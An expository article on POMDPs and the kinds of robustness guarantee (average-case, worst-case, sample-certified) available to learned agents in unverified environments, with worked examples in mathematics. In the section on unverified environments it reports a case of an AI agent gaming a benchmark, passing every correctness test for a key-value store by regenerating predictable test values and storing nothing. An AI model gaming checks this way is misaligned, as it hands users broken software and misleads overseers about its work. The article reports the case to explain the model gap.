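# Partial observability as a model of environmental uncertainty, and the robustness guarantees it can give learned AI agents

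## POMDPs, belief states and the forms a robustness guarantee can take

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step while seeing only part of what matters to its choices. Operations researchers studied the model first. AI researchers adopted it in the 1990s for planning and for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It is now used in robotics, healthcare and network protocols. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a typical case, a robot moving about a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or stays put when it should move, and a T-junction can look like an L-junction to its sensors. It has a map but is not certain of its position on it.

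The hidden fact can also be a property of the environment, such as the strength of the wind or the grip of the floor. "Environment" here means everything that determines what happens, and what the agent observes, after each action. A designer can list the environments that seem possible and include which one is real in the hidden state. A policy computed for that POMDP then has to handle every environment on the list. This is an attractive basis for claiming that a robot or a trained AI agent is robust, but it is much less clear how far such a claim applies to a learned agent when nobody has compared its actual environment with the list.

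### States, policies and controllers

A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the state. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average, either over a fixed number of steps or over an endless run in which a discount factor $\gamma<1$ shrinks later rewards.

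A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never sees $s'$, so its policy must work from the history of past actions and observations. Researchers in formal verification usually call a policy a "strategy".

A policy may need memory to have any chance of reaching its goal safely. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six cells, two of which look the same to it. If the policy always responds to the same observation with the same action, the robot has no chance of reaching the goal without entering a hazardous cell. A policy with a little memory goes east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot is in the right one of the two cells, and then turns south.

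Histories grow without limit, so a practical policy needs some way to compress them. A finite-state controller does this with a finite set of nodes, each of which specifies an action and, for each possible observation, the next node. Newer versions also let the action depend on the latest observation and allow random choices. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent facing two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that brings a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. The best long-run policy needs only a few nodes. The agent keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five and the controller needs many more nodes.

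Controllers also have a property that matters for guarantees. Once a controller runs in a given finite POMDP, no choices remain open, and what is left is a Markov chain, a purely random process over pairs of a state $s$ and a node $n$. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, computes the controller's value by solving one linear equation for each pair:

$$V(s,n)=R(s,a_n)+\gamma\sum_{s',\,o}T(s,a_n,s')\,O(s',a_n,o)\,V(s',n_o)$$

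Here $a_n$ is the action at node $n$, and $n_o$ is the node that follows observation $o$. Trained agents seldom have this form and more often use a recurrent neural network as memory. The network carries a list of real numbers from step to step, so it has infinitely many possible states. According to Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the exact value of such a network is generally intractable to compute, and researchers usually estimate it by running simulations.

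### The belief state

Another way to compress the history is to keep a belief state: a probability for each hidden state, given the model and everything that has happened so far. If $b$ is the belief state before action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state $s'$. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

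Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall stops the robot at either end. The robot recognises the goal, but the other three cells look alike, and at first each has probability one third. After the robot moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of the first, second and fourth cells are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot would probably have reached the goal from the second cell, so not seeing it makes the fourth cell more likely.

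An agent can plan using the belief state in place of the whole history. The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once an agent has computed it correctly, further detail about the past adds no information about the current state. One can therefore treat the belief states as the states of a new, fully observed MDP. Norman, Parker and Zou, in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, state that the best achievable probability of reaching a target, or expected reward on the way to it, is the same in the belief MDP as in the original POMDP.

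### Two routes and an uncertain wind

To illustrate the update, imagine that a robot has to reach a destination by a short route or a long one. The short route is good in calm weather and very bad in wind, and the long route is the same in both.

| | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | +10 | −40 |
| Long route | +4 | +4 |

The probability of wind is 0.1. Before it sets off, the robot may run one weather test, which costs 1 and gives the correct report with probability 0.85 whatever the weather. In POMDP terms, the weather is the hidden state, the actions are the test and the two routes, and the observations are the reports "calm" and "windy". The test does not change the weather. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) describes a similar choice for a drone, which can safely take a short path past obstacles in light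 wind but needs a detour through open space in stronger wind.

Because the weather does not change during the test, the sum in Bayes' rule reduces to the prior probability. After a "calm" report the probability of wind is

$$\frac{0.15\times 0.1}{0.15\times 0.1+0.85\times 0.9}=\frac{0.015}{0.780}\approx 0.019,$$

and after a "windy" report it is

$$\frac{0.85\times 0.1}{0.85\times 0.1+0.15\times 0.9}=\frac{0.085}{0.220}\approx 0.386.$$

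Because wind is rare, calm is still more likely than wind after a "windy" report. The report can still determine the choice of route, because the short route is better on average only when the probability of wind is below 0.12.

These figures depend on the model being right about the prior, the accuracy of the test, and how errors arise. If the prior or the accuracy is wrong, the belief state is inaccurate. A mistake about how errors arise has a subtler effect: the belief state is no longer a complete summary of the history. Suppose the robot can test twice and the model treats the two errors as independent, but the sensor sometimes jams and repeats one reading all day. After one "calm" and one "windy" report, the two updates cancel and the probability of wind returns to 0.1, as if the robot had never tested. But a sensor that has given two different readings is not jammed, so its next reading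 deserves more trust than the first reading of the day did. The belief state has lost that information, although the history still contains it. A modeller who had thought of jamming could make the summary complete again by adding it to the hidden state.

Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best behaviour given a "complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. They explain that the belief MDP can reward an agent for merely believing it is in a good state because the belief comes from a correct model and so matches the true probabilities. Without a correct model, an agent's expected reward may be high but differ from what it actually receives.

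### Three forms of guarantee

When several environments are possible, "this policy is robust" can mean different things. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$.

An average-case guarantee puts a weight $w_i$ on each environment, with the weights adding up to 1, and has the form

$$\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)\;\ge\; v.$$

This guarantee covers the weighted average over environments, not each environment separately. In *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021), the weights are the probabilities with which one MDP is drawn from a finite set at the start of each episode. The agent isn't told which MDP was drawn, and the average is what it can expect to earn over many episodes. The average is harder to interpret when there will be only one deployment and the weights are somebody's opinion. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon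 Objectives* that optimising under an arbitrary prior can conceal poor behaviour in one of the candidate models. In the route example, the short route has the better average, 5 against 4 for the long route, but it loses 40 one time in ten.

A worst-case guarantee drops the weights and holds for each environment in a set:

$$V_i(\pi)\;\ge\; v\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in the environment set.}$$

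The best such policy maximises the lowest value, $\max_\pi\min_i V_i(\pi)$. The planner must commit to one policy, which is then judged by its value in the environment that suits it least, so the policy can react to what it observes but cannot rely on knowing which environment it is in. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) motivates this with the example of experts who disagree about a model for preserving an endangered bird species. If there is no reason to trust one expert over another, any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The paper acknowledges that the experts must express rewards on the same scale, or an expert who happens to use large numbers will bias the policy.

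Without a prior, Bayes' rule can't assign probabilities to the environments. Brice and colleagues therefore keep a separate belief state for each environment and rule out an environment once the history is impossible in it. For the robot with two routes, a "calm" report has probability 0.85 in calm weather and 0.15 in wind, so it rules out neither environment. The 0.019 probability of wind can no longer be calculated, because it depended on the prior of 0.1.

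The worst-case value is the minimum of $V_i$ over environments, but each $V_i$ is an average over chance within its environment, so a policy with a good worst-case value can still have some terrible individual runs.

The remaining form uses a sample of environments. Schnitzer and colleagues assume that environments, which they index by a parameter $\theta$ such as wind strength, come from some unknown probability distribution. They define the violation risk of a policy as the probability that a newly drawn environment gives it less than a stated value $v$:

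$$r(\pi,v)=\Pr\{\theta : V_\theta(\pi)<v\}.$$

The guarantee is then that

$$\Pr\{\,r(\pi,v)\le\varepsilon\,\}\;\ge\;1-\eta.$$

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The risk bound $\varepsilon$ limits the probability that the policy falls short of the certified value in the next environment, while the confidence level $1-\eta$ allows for the chance that the sample behind the certificate was unrepresentative. For their drone, Schnitzer and colleagues obtain a certified value of 0.71, a risk bound of 0.027 and a confidence of 99%. This means that in all but at most 2.7% of environments, the drone has at least a 0.71 probability of reaching its target without hitting anything, and that the method produces a false guarantee at most 1% of the time. Their experiments use memoryless policies in fully observed environments, but the theorem holds for any policy whose value one can bound from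 below in each sampled environment.

A certificate of this kind limits how often the value falls short, but not by how much. If the true probability of wind is 0.1, the short route achieves its value of 10 with a violation risk of exactly 0.1, which may sound tolerable to someone who doesn't know about the −40 outcome in wind.

Suppose the robot meets something the modeller left out, such as ice. The average-case guarantee gives ice a weight of zero, so outcomes on ice can't change the sum. The worst-case guarantee takes the minimum over calm and windy only. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) explicitly assumes that the true model is in the set, which makes the lowest value over the set a lower bound for the true model. The certified guarantee covers more because nobody has to list the environments in advance. If icy days come from the same distribution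 as the sampled days, the risk bound covers them even if the sample contained none. It doesn't cover them if the distribution changes, for example when all the sampling took place in summer and the robot is deployed in January.

### Unverified environments

An unverified environment is a deployment environment that nobody has checked against the model. It may still fit the model perfectly. If it doesn't fit, because the true environment is not among those the model contains, the model is misspecified. "Unverified" describes only the environment, so even a policy with a machine-checked proof can run in an unverified environment.

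So a robustness claim has to answer two separate questions. Is the policy good in the model? And is the model true of the place where the policy will run? All three guarantees address only the first. (Whether the rewards express what people actually want is a further question, and just as real.)

Smith (1985) raised this distinction in *The Limits of Correctness*, at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, when he asked what it would mean to prove a military computer system correct. Ladkin, who calls Smith's conclusion about program verification drastic, reports Smith's reasoning that engineers write a program in terms of a model of the problem, and that mathematical verification has no bearing on how that model relates to the world. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) also write in their survey, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, that provable guarantees "relate to the model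 and not the actual system". They say the biggest barrier to certifying a system is ensuring that the formal model agrees with the assumptions from earlier design stages.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, apply the same division to software written by AI agents. There is an evaluation gap when an evaluator accepts a program that breaks its requirements within the model, and a sound proof can close it. The model gap is the difference between the model and the deployment environment. They argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can in general certify that this gap is closed, because tests and observations cover only part of the world and a model that was once accurate goes out of date, as when a driver update leaves a program with less memory. This argument is limited to open and changing systems, so an engineer could still check much of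 the two-route model on a fenced track with a wind machine.

One of their cases shows why the model gap deserves particular attention when optimisation produces the agent. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. It achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the agent's program regenerated them on demand and stored nothing. A human programmer might never have noticed that the test data differed from real data in this way. A search for higher scores tends to find such differences because exploiting them is an easy way to raise the score.

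In work on POMDPs, the assumption about the world is often a single item in a list. In *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017) compute strategies for a robot among moving obstacles, with guarantees on the probability of reaching the goal without a collision. The first assumption they list is that the robot knows the strategies of all the obstacles. The proof is valid whether or not this is true of the real obstacles. The assumption could well be true for machines on fixed schedules, but it is a guess for people in a corridor.

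Some of the checking can happen during deployment. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives a monitor from the verified model. The monitor checks each real transition against those the model allows, and a fallback controller takes over when one isn't allowed. This works best when the model makes some outcomes impossible. A POMDP often gives every observation some positive probability in every state, so no single observation can contradict it. The robot's weather test can give either of its two reports in either weather. On a still but icy morning it would most likely report "calm", and the update would put the probability of wind at 0.019, but the belief state has no entry for ice.

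## Encoding an unknown environment as a hidden state

In the route example, only the weather is hidden from the robot. A real robot also has a position and a battery level, which it may know only roughly, and the environment affects how both change. A modeller can handle this by adding a label for the robot's environment to every ordinary state and hiding that label from the robot.

### The product construction

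Suppose there are $n$ candidate environments with the same states, actions and observations. Environment $i$ has its own transition function $T_i$, observation function $O_i$, reward function $R_i$ and distribution $b_i$ over starting states. The states of the combined POMDP are the pairs $(s,i)$, so there are $n$ times as many as before. The transition and observation functions are

$$\hat T\big((s,i),a,(s',j)\big)=\begin{cases}T_i(s,a,s') & \text{if } j=i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \hat O\big((s',i),a,o\big)=O_i(s',a,o).$$

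From a pair with label $i$, the process moves as it would in environment $i$, and the label never changes. The agent receives only the observation $o$, so anything it learns about the label comes from its observations. The reward for action $a$ in $(s,i)$ is $R_i(s,a)$. If the modeller gives environment $i$ the prior probability $w_i$, the process starts in $(s,i)$ with probability $w_i\,b_i(s)$.

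Because the label never changes, runs that start with label $i$ have the same probabilities as runs in environment $i$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in the combined POMDP is therefore $\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$, the quantity an average-case guarantee bounds. The ordinary belief update now estimates both the state and the environment. Adding up the belief over all pairs with label $i$ gives the probability of environment $i$, which rises whenever the agent observes something that was more likely there than elsewhere.

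The robot with two routes has two ordinary states, "at the start" and "at the destination". Combining these with two kinds of weather gives four pairs. Both routes lead to the destination in any weather, so the transitions are the same in both environments. The weather affects only the reward for the short route and the test's reports.

Hiding which environment is real can make planning much harder. A computer can find the best policy for a fully observed MDP with a fixed number of steps in polynomial time. With several candidate MDPs and no knowledge of which is real, the worst-case version of the problem is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as planning in a general POMDP, and most computer scientists expect such problems to need exponential time. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) traces such jumps to whether a model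 keeps its type when the environment is drawn at random and hidden. A hidden mixture of MDPs is no longer an MDP, since the agent can't see the whole state, but a mixture of "blind" models, in which every state looks the same, is still blind, and the problem for those is NP-complete with one environment or many.

### With or without a prior

If the modeller supplies the weights $w_i$, the model is an ordinary POMDP, and any POMDP solver can be used on it. If the candidates are fully observed MDPs, it is a latent MDP. Evidence also changes the candidates' probabilities by a definite amount, as when a "calm" report lowered the probability of wind from 0.1 to 0.019. Supplying weights is the natural choice when they are real frequencies, for instance when the robot will make the trip every day and the site has years of weather records.

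A multi-environment POMDP assigns no probabilities to its possible environments. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates why this is useful with a medical guideline that has to work for two populations of patients, when doctors can't tell which population a patient belongs to. The treatment may depend on how the patient responds, but it should have a high probability of success in both populations.

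The literature is inconsistent about whether such a model counts as a POMDP. Raskin and Sankur describe multi-environment MDPs as a special class of POMDPs, and so does *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024). Bovy and colleagues (2026) deny that multi-environment POMDPs are a subclass of POMDPs, because they have no distribution over the environments. The disagreement matters less when the goal is to succeed with probability 1. A weighted average of success probabilities can equal 1 only if every environment with a positive weight has success probability 1, so any weights work as long as they are all positive. For expected rewards, the choice of weights does matter, and a solver needs them as input.

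Choosing a neutral-looking prior does not avoid this problem. Bovy and colleagues (2025) give an example with one state, one step and two actions. In environment 1, the first action earns 1 and the second loses 1. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. Choosing an action by tossing a fair coin gives an expected reward of 0 in both environments, and no policy has a better worst case. But with a prior of one half on each environment, every policy averages 0, so a POMDP solver could correctly return "always take the first action" as optimal, even though that policy is certain to lose 1 in environment 2.

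In a less obvious case from Brice and colleagues, two of the four available actions are each best in one environment, and tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two guarantees 0.75, although neither is best in any environment. Such guarantees are averages over both the coin toss and chance in the environment, and they assume that the environment was fixed without knowledge of how the coin would land.

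### An adversary that chooses the starting belief

There is still an exact link between the two kinds of model. Fix a policy $\pi$ and let an imaginary adversary, which the literature calls "nature", choose the weights. Since a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest term,

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_i V_i(\pi).$$

For any policy, the worst prior puts all its weight on the environment where that policy does worst. So a multi-environment POMDP is the product construction in which nature chooses the prior after seeing the policy. Bovy and colleagues call this an adversarial-belief POMDP and prove that it has the same value as the original multi-environment POMDP and that policies carry over between the two. Their version adds an opening step in which the agent learns nothing and has no choice to make, and it divides later rewards by the discount factor to offset the delay.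 Because of this equivalence, methods that compute a POMDP's value for every starting belief at once also work for multi-environment POMDPs.

The theorem also gives a conversion in the other direction. If nature may choose the starting state of a POMDP, one can turn each possible choice into a separate environment. These environments differ only in their first transition, which puts the agent in the chosen state. Combining the two conversions turns any multi-environment POMDP into one whose environments all share an observation function, with only a polynomial increase in size.

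The route example shows how uncertainty about a sensor can become uncertainty about transitions. As first described, the two environments differ in how likely the test is to report "calm". We can model this difference in the transitions instead by adding two states, "the display reads calm" and "the display reads windy", and assuming the robot reads the display perfectly. Running the test then leads to the "calm" display state with probability 0.85 in calm weather and 0.15 in wind. The observation function is now the same in both environments, and the transition probabilities account for the test's error. The requirement that all environments in a hidden-model POMDP share an observation function is therefore less restrictive than it looks. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* also describes adding intermediate states in this way.

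Moving all the uncertainty into the observations requires many more states. Bovy and colleagues start from environments that share an observation function and build a state that holds one copy of the world for each environment, $(s_1,\dots,s_n)$. At every step, each copy moves by its own transition function, so the combined transitions are the same whatever the true environment is. The environment determines only which copy produces the agent's observations and rewards. With ten ordinary states and five environments, this construction has 100,000 states, compared with 50 for the product construction.

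The rewards must be able to differ between environments. The coin-toss example has only one possible observation, so if two versions of it could differ only in their observation functions, they would be identical. The best policy would then not need a coin, and it would be wrong for the original problem.

Given these results, a reader can tell little about how general a claim like "robust to uncertain transitions" is without knowing what the states contain. For example, a model with uncertain transitions can include faulty sensors if the modeller puts the sensor readings into the state.

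### A list of environments or a range of probabilities

A finite list works well for alternatives that differ in kind, such as the different actuator faults a robot might have. It works less well for probabilities estimated from data, because an estimate of 0.3 with a margin of error allows infinitely many values. A robust MDP replaces the list with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition function that meets certain constraints. In the most common version, each transition probability lies in an interval, and the probabilities of all transitions from a state under a given action must add up to 1. A robust POMDP is a robust MDP with partial observability.

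Most algorithms for such models also assume that the uncertainty is *rectangular*, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for another. Suilen and colleagues explain that this lets the planner solve a small minimisation problem for each state and action separately at each step of the computation, and that these problems are easy when the uncertainty is expressed as intervals. If the choices depend on one another, even evaluating a given policy can become NP-hard.

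The price of this convenience is that nature can combine the worst parts of different environments. Bovy and colleagues have an example in which this is easy to see. Conservationists can control the feral cats that hunt an endangered bird, or do nothing. The bird population is low, middle or high, and two experts disagree about how it will change after a step of cat control:

| Population before | Expert 1: low / middle / high after | Expert 2: low / middle / high after |
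|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 / 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.75 / 0.15 |
| High | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.80 |

Expert 1 thinks that cat control does little when birds are scarce and works better as their numbers grow. Expert 2 thinks it works best when birds are scarce. Suppose that the population is low and the conservationists control the cats for two steps. On Expert 1's figures, the probability of a high population afterwards is

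$$0.60\times0.05+0.35\times0.40+0.05\times0.90=0.215,$$

and on Expert 2's it is 0.29. The worst case over the list is therefore 0.215. If nature may choose each row of the table separately, it takes Expert 1's row for a low population and Expert 2's rows for the other two. The probability drops to

$$0.60\times0.05+0.35\times0.15+0.05\times0.80\approx 0.12.$$

Intervals that just span the two experts' figures give the same result. Cat control now looks poor at every population level, which neither expert believes, so a planner might reject it. The lower figure is too pessimistic here because each expert's rows belong together as a set. It would be reasonable if the uncertainty in each row came from a separate small data set, since the errors could then all be in the same direction.

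A list can also include different kinds of disagreement. A third expert in the example accepts Expert 1's table but thinks a middle population looks high to observers with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The modeller can add this view as another environment. But the list will not include a true value between the experts' figures, and good results at both ends of a range do not in general guarantee a good result in the middle.

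Someone also has to decide how wide the intervals should be. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) points out that robust planning methods take the intervals or sets as known in advance. It instead starts with a finished policy and a minimum acceptable performance, and examines how far the observation function can deviate before the policy falls below that minimum. An engineer who can't justify an interval beforehand may still be able to judge whether the resulting tolerance leaves enough margin for the sensor.

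### Environments that stay fixed and environments that change

So far the environment has been unknown but fixed. Winds can also change during a trip. If the modeller knows how often they do, the label can change by a known rule. Let $K(i,j)$ be the probability of switching from environment $i$ to environment $j$ in one step. Then

$$\hat T\big((s,i),a,(s',j)\big)=K(i,j)\,T_i(s,a,s'),$$

and the model is still an ordinary POMDP. The product construction is the special case in which $K(i,i)=1$.

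Switching makes old evidence less valuable. In the route example, the probability of wind after a "calm" report was 0.019, below the 0.12 at which the long route becomes better on average. Suppose the weather changes with probability 0.2 between the report and the robot's departure. The probability of wind at departure is then $0.8\times0.019+0.2\times0.981\approx0.21$, so the robot should take the long route even after a "calm" report. The same is true for any probability of change above about 0.105.

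A modeller who knows that the environment can change, but not how, may let nature choose the environment again at every step. This is the most cautious option, but it can discard information that the agent has. Raskin and Sankur object to earlier work that treated nature's choices at each round as independent, because this ignores what the agent could learn from the history and so tends to give overly pessimistic guarantees.

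*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent can't see its position, but it can tell whether there is an obstacle in its row. A policy tuned to any one of the three environments hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the others. A robust controller with two memory nodes uses its observations to infer where the obstacle is, and its probability of a collision is at most about 2% in all three. The memory helps only because the obstacle stays in place, and it would be of little use if the obstacle could move at every step.

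The main models differ in these respects as follows.

| Model | Possible environments | Prior | Change during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent MDP | Finite list of fully observed MDPs | Yes | None |
| Multi-environment POMDP | Finite list of POMDPs | No | None |
| Hidden-model POMDP | Finite list with a shared observation function | No | None |
| POMDP with a switching label | Finite list | Yes | By known probabilities |
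| Robust POMDP | Uncertainty set, often intervals | No | Usually allowed at every step |

*Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012) computes policies for a probabilistic and an adversarial version of the same problem. An autonomous vehicle has to reach the end of a road without hitting a pedestrian. The vehicle sees the pedestrian's position but not the pedestrian's mode, which is either staying on the pavement or crossing. In the probabilistic version, the vehicle averages the two modes' transition probabilities, weighted by its current belief, and the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9454. In the adversarial version, an adversary can choose any mode at each step that the belief has not ruled out, and the best guaranteed probability of success is 0.9033.

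The higher figure comes from a model that behaves as if the pedestrian's mode were drawn again at every step, rather than fixed at the start. The vehicle updates its belief by a hand-written rule, which adds 0.1 to the probability of "staying" for each step the pedestrian spends on the pavement, up to a maximum of 0.8. In the resulting model the pedestrian eventually crosses with probability 1, whereas a pedestrian who had decided at the start to stay would never cross. Planning for the worst case also doesn't necessarily make a policy more cautious. The adversarial policy was slightly more aggressive than the probabilistic one, accelerating in two situations in which the probabilistic policy does not. This is probably because nature can keep the pedestrian on the pavement for ever, so waiting for the pedestrian to cross may achieve nothing.

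In some models, a policy has the same worst-case value whether or not nature has to repeat its earlier choice when the process returns to a state. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that this holds for robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty when both the agent and nature use memoryless policies. Policies for POMDPs usually need memory, so a modeller can't count on this result there.

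The order of moves can matter too. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which a single unknown number, between 0.1 and 0.9, affects two actions in opposite ways. The agent can expect a reward of 55 if nature chooses the number after seeing the agent's action, and 75 if nature has to choose without seeing it.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) classifies methods for robust POMDPs by how far nature's earlier choices constrain its later ones and by who moves first. It finds a mismatch in a well-known work by Saghafian, which defines the problem with one fixed but unknown model but uses an algorithm that lets the model change at every step. Readers of a robustness claim should therefore check which problem the algorithm solves, as well as which one the introduction describes. A lower bound that holds against a changing environment also holds for a fixed one drawn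 from the same set, because nature can always choose not to change anything, but a bound for fixed environments may not hold if the environment changes.

### Hidden objects in a drone search

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (2018), Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues encountered the encoding problem when they used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to plan for a drone that searches a grid for objects, brings them back to its base and recharges its battery when necessary. PRISM takes a model and computes the probabilities of events in it, or a policy that maximizes or minimizes them.

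They began with a drone that followed a fixed search path over a 7 by 4 grid, where two objects can be placed in 378 ways. They built a separate model of about 200,000 states for each placement and averaged the results. Averaging works for a fixed path because the drone's behaviour doesn't depend on which model it is in. The worst of the 378 results also gives a worst-case guarantee over placements, which the average doesn't provide.

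The same approach fails when PRISM has to choose the path. If the positions of the objects are constants in a fully observed model, the best policy is to fly straight to them. The team therefore wanted to make the positions part of the hidden state of a POMDP, which is the product construction with placements as labels. PRISM had a prototype extension for POMDPs, but it used only basic techniques and did not scale to the problem.

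They went back to a fully observed MDP and changed what the state contained. In place of the objects' positions, it recorded which cells the drone had already explored and how many objects were still missing. When the drone searched a new cell, it found an object with probability

$$p=\frac{\text{objects left}}{\text{unexplored cells left}}.$$

PRISM could solve this version, although the models became large. For a 6-by-4 grid with two objects, the model had 149,723,921 states, and the computation took about eight and a half minutes. Much of the size comes from the list of explored cells, since 24 cells allow almost 17 million combinations before counting the drone's position and battery. The team calls scalability a clear limitation and suggests that better POMDP tools would help significantly, because a real drone has to decide from its sensors alone.

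The formula for $p$ has a prior built into it. It is exact if all placements of the objects in separate cells are equally likely, the objects don't move, and the drone always notices an object in a cell it searches. Under those conditions, the explored cells and the number of missing objects are a sufficient statistic, so the MDP is a hand-made belief MDP for the POMDP that the team could not solve. The mission times that PRISM minimised are then averages over random placements, as in any model with a prior.

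Real objects often break these conditions. Suppose the two objects always lie in neighbouring cells, as pieces of wreckage might. The drone has found one in the middle of the grid, and 20 cells remain unexplored, including the four next to the object, which are equally likely to hold the other one. The formula gives each of the 20 cells a probability of 0.05, but the true probability is 0.25 for each of the four neighbours and zero for the rest. To fix this, the modeller would have to add the first object's location to the state, which does not record it, and change the formula to use it.

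Someone who hides the objects and can predict the drone's path will choose the cells it searches last. Optimising for the average over random placements does not protect against this. A worst-case policy would treat each placement as a separate environment, and would probably have to randomise the drone's path.

An imperfect sensor causes a different problem. When one object is missing and one cell is unexplored, the formula gives $p=1$, so the drone in the model always finds everything. A real drone that had overlooked an object would finish with every cell explored and one object still missing. The model has no state from which the search could continue in that situation.

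## Computing policies for the average case and the worst case

Finding a good policy is harder than adding the candidate environments to the hidden state. For the robot with two routes, it takes a few lines of arithmetic. Solvers for larger problems do much the same calculation with shortcuts.

### The route example by hand

The robot has six deterministic policies. It can take either route without testing, or it can run the test and fix a route for each of the two reports, which gives four more. Let $p$ be the probability of wind. The short route earns $10(1-p)-40p=10-50p$ on average, and the long route earns 4. If the robot tests and takes the short route only after a "calm" report, it earns

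$$-1+0.85\times10+0.15\times4=8.1$$

on average in calm weather and

$$-1+0.15\times(-40)+0.85\times4=-3.6$$

in wind, or $8.1-11.7p$ overall. The other three policies pay for the test and then ignore the report or do the opposite of what it suggests. Each of them earns less in both kinds of weather than one of the policies in this table:

| Policy | Calm | Windy | Average at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
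| Short route | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Test, then short route only if "calm" | 8.1 | −3.6 | 6.93 |
| Long route | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The short route and the test policy are equally good when $10-50p=8.1-11.7p$, which gives $p=1.9/38.3\approx0.05$. The test policy and the long route are equally good at $p=4.1/11.7\approx0.35$. So the robot should take the short route without testing if the probability of wind is below 0.05, test if it is between 0.05 and 0.35, and take the long route if it is above 0.35. At the prior of 0.1, testing is best and earns 6.93. A moderate error in the prior would not change the best policy, but the value of 6.93 would be wrong.

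The worst case for each policy is the lower of the two weather entries in its row. These are −40, −3.6 and 4, so the best policy is the long route. Randomising can't improve on it, because no policy earns more than 4 on average in wind. If wind has probability 0.1, the robot earns 2.93 less per trip on average with the long route than with the best average-case policy. The −3.6 is itself an average over trips in wind. The test falsely reports "calm" on 15% of those trips, and the robot then ends up with −41.

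### Alpha-vectors and the least favourable prior

The calm and windy entries for a policy form an *alpha-vector*, a list of what the policy earns on average from each hidden state. The policy's value at a belief state is the sum of these entries, each weighted by the probability of its hidden state. With two hidden states, this value is a straight line in $p$, and the best value at each $p$ is given by the highest line. In the example, the best value follows the short route's line until $p=0.05$, then the test policy's line until $p=0.35$, and stays at 4 after that.

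The same lines give the worst-case value. In the adversarial-belief model, nature chooses the prior after seeing the policy. If the number of steps is fixed and the agent may randomise, the value is the same when nature has to choose first:

$$\max_\pi\min_i V_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_w\max_\pi\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi).$$

Bovy and colleagues (2026) derive this from the min-max theorem for zero-sum games. To compute the right-hand side, one finds the best average value for each prior, then the prior that makes this value lowest, called the *least favourable prior*. In the route example, the lowest value is 4, and every prior that gives wind a probability of about 0.35 or more attains it.

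A policy with the best worst-case value must be a best reply to the least favourable prior. If its worst-case value is $v$, it earns at least $v$ in every environment, so it averages at least $v$ under any prior, and no policy can average more than $v$ under the least favourable prior. However, a best reply to that prior may not have the best worst-case value. Where the lines for the test policy and the long route cross, the test policy is also a best reply, but it earns only −3.6 in wind. The POMDP solver in the coin-toss example could go wrong for the same reason.

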